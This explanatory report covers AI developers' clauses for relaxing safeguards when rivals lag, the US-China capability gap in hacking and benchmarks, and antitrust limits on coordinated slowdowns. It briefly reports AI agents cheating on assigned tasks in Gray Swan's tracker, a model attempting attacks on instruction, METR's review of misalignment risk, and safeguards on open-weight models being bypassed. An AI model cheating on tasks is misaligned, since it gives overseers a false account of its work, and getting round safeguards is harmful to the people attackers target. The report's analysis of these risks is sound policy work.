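Developers have long worried that their own caution could benefit less careful rivals, and some have written exceptions for this into their safety policies. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully add to it. It must also announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the rival.

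The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its contribution to the total risk would then be small. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework likewise notes that one company's security measures achieve much less if others do not adopt them.

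Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have used its clause. OpenAI would have to announce it publicly if it did, and its decisions about Astra added restrictions. But Anthropic's policy change had a broader effect than a single use of the clause would have, because it weakened the promise for every future model. Fear of displacement was enough to cause the change, before anyone had measured how much displacement there was.

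The clauses also create a risk. Suppose a careless developer releases a model that helps attackers, and two careful ones relax their safeguards in response. Each careful developer can truthfully say that it added little to the danger, yet all three models are now easier to misuse. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can relax its safeguards, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

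*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that such self-assessment is dangerous even when everyone acts in good faith. It draws a comparison with Boeing, which did much of the 737 MAX's safety certification itself while under pressure to keep up with Airbus. Small compromises came to seem normal because nothing had yet gone wrong. The paper examines three disasters and no companies that avoided one, so it can explain how safety promises erode but not how often they do. It recommends outside evaluators who do not depend on the developer for access or money.

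### The lead over China

Opponents of restraint usually see China as the rival that would gain from it. How far Chinese models now trail depends on the measure. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's December test of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that the gap has not shrunk much since GLM-5.2.

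A few months can still make a large difference in ability. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, found in its joint test with AISI that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate set of 41 tasks about exploiting software flaws, Kimi never reached the most serious outcome, while the best models reached it 20 times on average. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was about level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5 percent against 83.8) but well behind at turning them into working attacks (54.4 against 78.0).

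Abiri uses broader benchmarks to argue that no lead is worth sacrificing safety rules for. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the American lead over China on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. The lead on a mathematics test fell from 24.3 points to 1.6. The MMLU figure exaggerates how far China had caught up, because both countries' best models were nearing the maximum score. But the gap did narrow, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI and received $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri argues that if these advantages could not preserve the lead, a few months gained by dropping safeguards will not either, and the added risk will remain after the lead is gone.

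The same figures also support the opposing argument. A lead of four to seven months is easy to lose, and a two-month pause in development would use up between 29 and 50 percent of it. It also matters which country reaches a dangerous ability first, because the leading Chinese developers publish their weights. Defenders have months to prepare when an American company gets there first and keeps its model closed, but they would have none if a Chinese open-weight model got there first. Anthropic holds a version of this view. *Project Glasswing* says that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries with different values.

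The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, adds that China's lenient regulation may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, describes Chinese companies as starting to close the gap on frontier models after overtaking Western ones on open-weight models. A lead might also last longer in future than it has so far. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a company three months ahead could extend its lead, and losing those months would be a bigger setback than we would expect from Abiri's data.

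This is a good argument against stopping development unilaterally, but it applies much less to withholding a finished model. Anthropic kept developing after April and had a better model two months later. It lost some sales, and therefore some money for computing power, but no research time.

Withholding a model may even protect a developer's lead. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, or training on its models' answers. The Decoder thinks Kimi's test results lend support to such allegations, which would also help explain how Chinese developers catch up with much less computing power. If the accusation is right, every public release helps Chinese developers, and a model that only vetted partners can use is much harder to copy. Kimi caught up with Mythos 5 quickly, but that does not refute this argument, because Fable 5,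 the public version of the same model, was on sale for most of that time.

Under 2023 measures that Abiri describes, Chinese developers must file their algorithms with the government, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values" before they release anything to the public. Regulators dropped a general licence requirement from the draft to encourage development. On paper, the rules are still stricter than the American federal review, which is voluntary. But the content rules concern what a model tells Chinese citizens, and Kimi K3 was released to the public with safeguards that did not stop it from attempting attacks when AISI and CAISI told it to.

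### Whether care follows borders

Customers can find a less careful supplier in their own country. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat on assigned tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

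All of these companies are American, and Google's two results are further apart than OpenAI's and xAI's. The rates measure how a model behaves, which is only indirect evidence of how carefully its developer decides what to release. For example, an agent that never cheats might still be very useful to a hacker who tells it openly what to do.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, grades companies' practices in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The American companies xAI and Meta received a D, as did the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek, and Alibaba received a D−. The grades depend partly on what a company publishes, which favours companies that write a lot about safety, and they predate Z.ai's decision to delay GLM-5.3.

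A good grade also shows only how a developer compares with others. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. METR tended to agree, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

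By these measures, a customer who leaves OpenAI for xAI may end up with a developer no more careful than Z.ai. Displacement between American companies is easier to prevent than displacement to China, because one American law could require the same precautions of both companies. For hacking, the clearest difference between the two countries is that the leading Chinese models are open-weight. CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust. The same would be true of an American open-weight model.

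### Why companies cannot simply agree to wait

If all developers waited together, none would lose customers by it. In September 2026 Anthropic declared its support for "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". Leaders of other American companies also publicly supported slowing down. Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

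On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. They alleged that these public statements amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. American antitrust law generally forbids rival companies to agree to limit what they sell, because customers then pay more or get less. It allows a company to hold back a product on its own, so Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview and OpenAI's about Astra are lawful if each company decided independently. The subscribers would have to prove an agreement, and similar speeches are weak evidence of one.

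Even a weak lawsuit can lead lawyers to advise companies against meeting to work out how to verify a slowdown. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring the delay, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

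Neither an agreement nor an American law would bind Moonshot or Z.ai. If every American developer stopped work for two months and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the lead AISI measured would fall to between two and five months.
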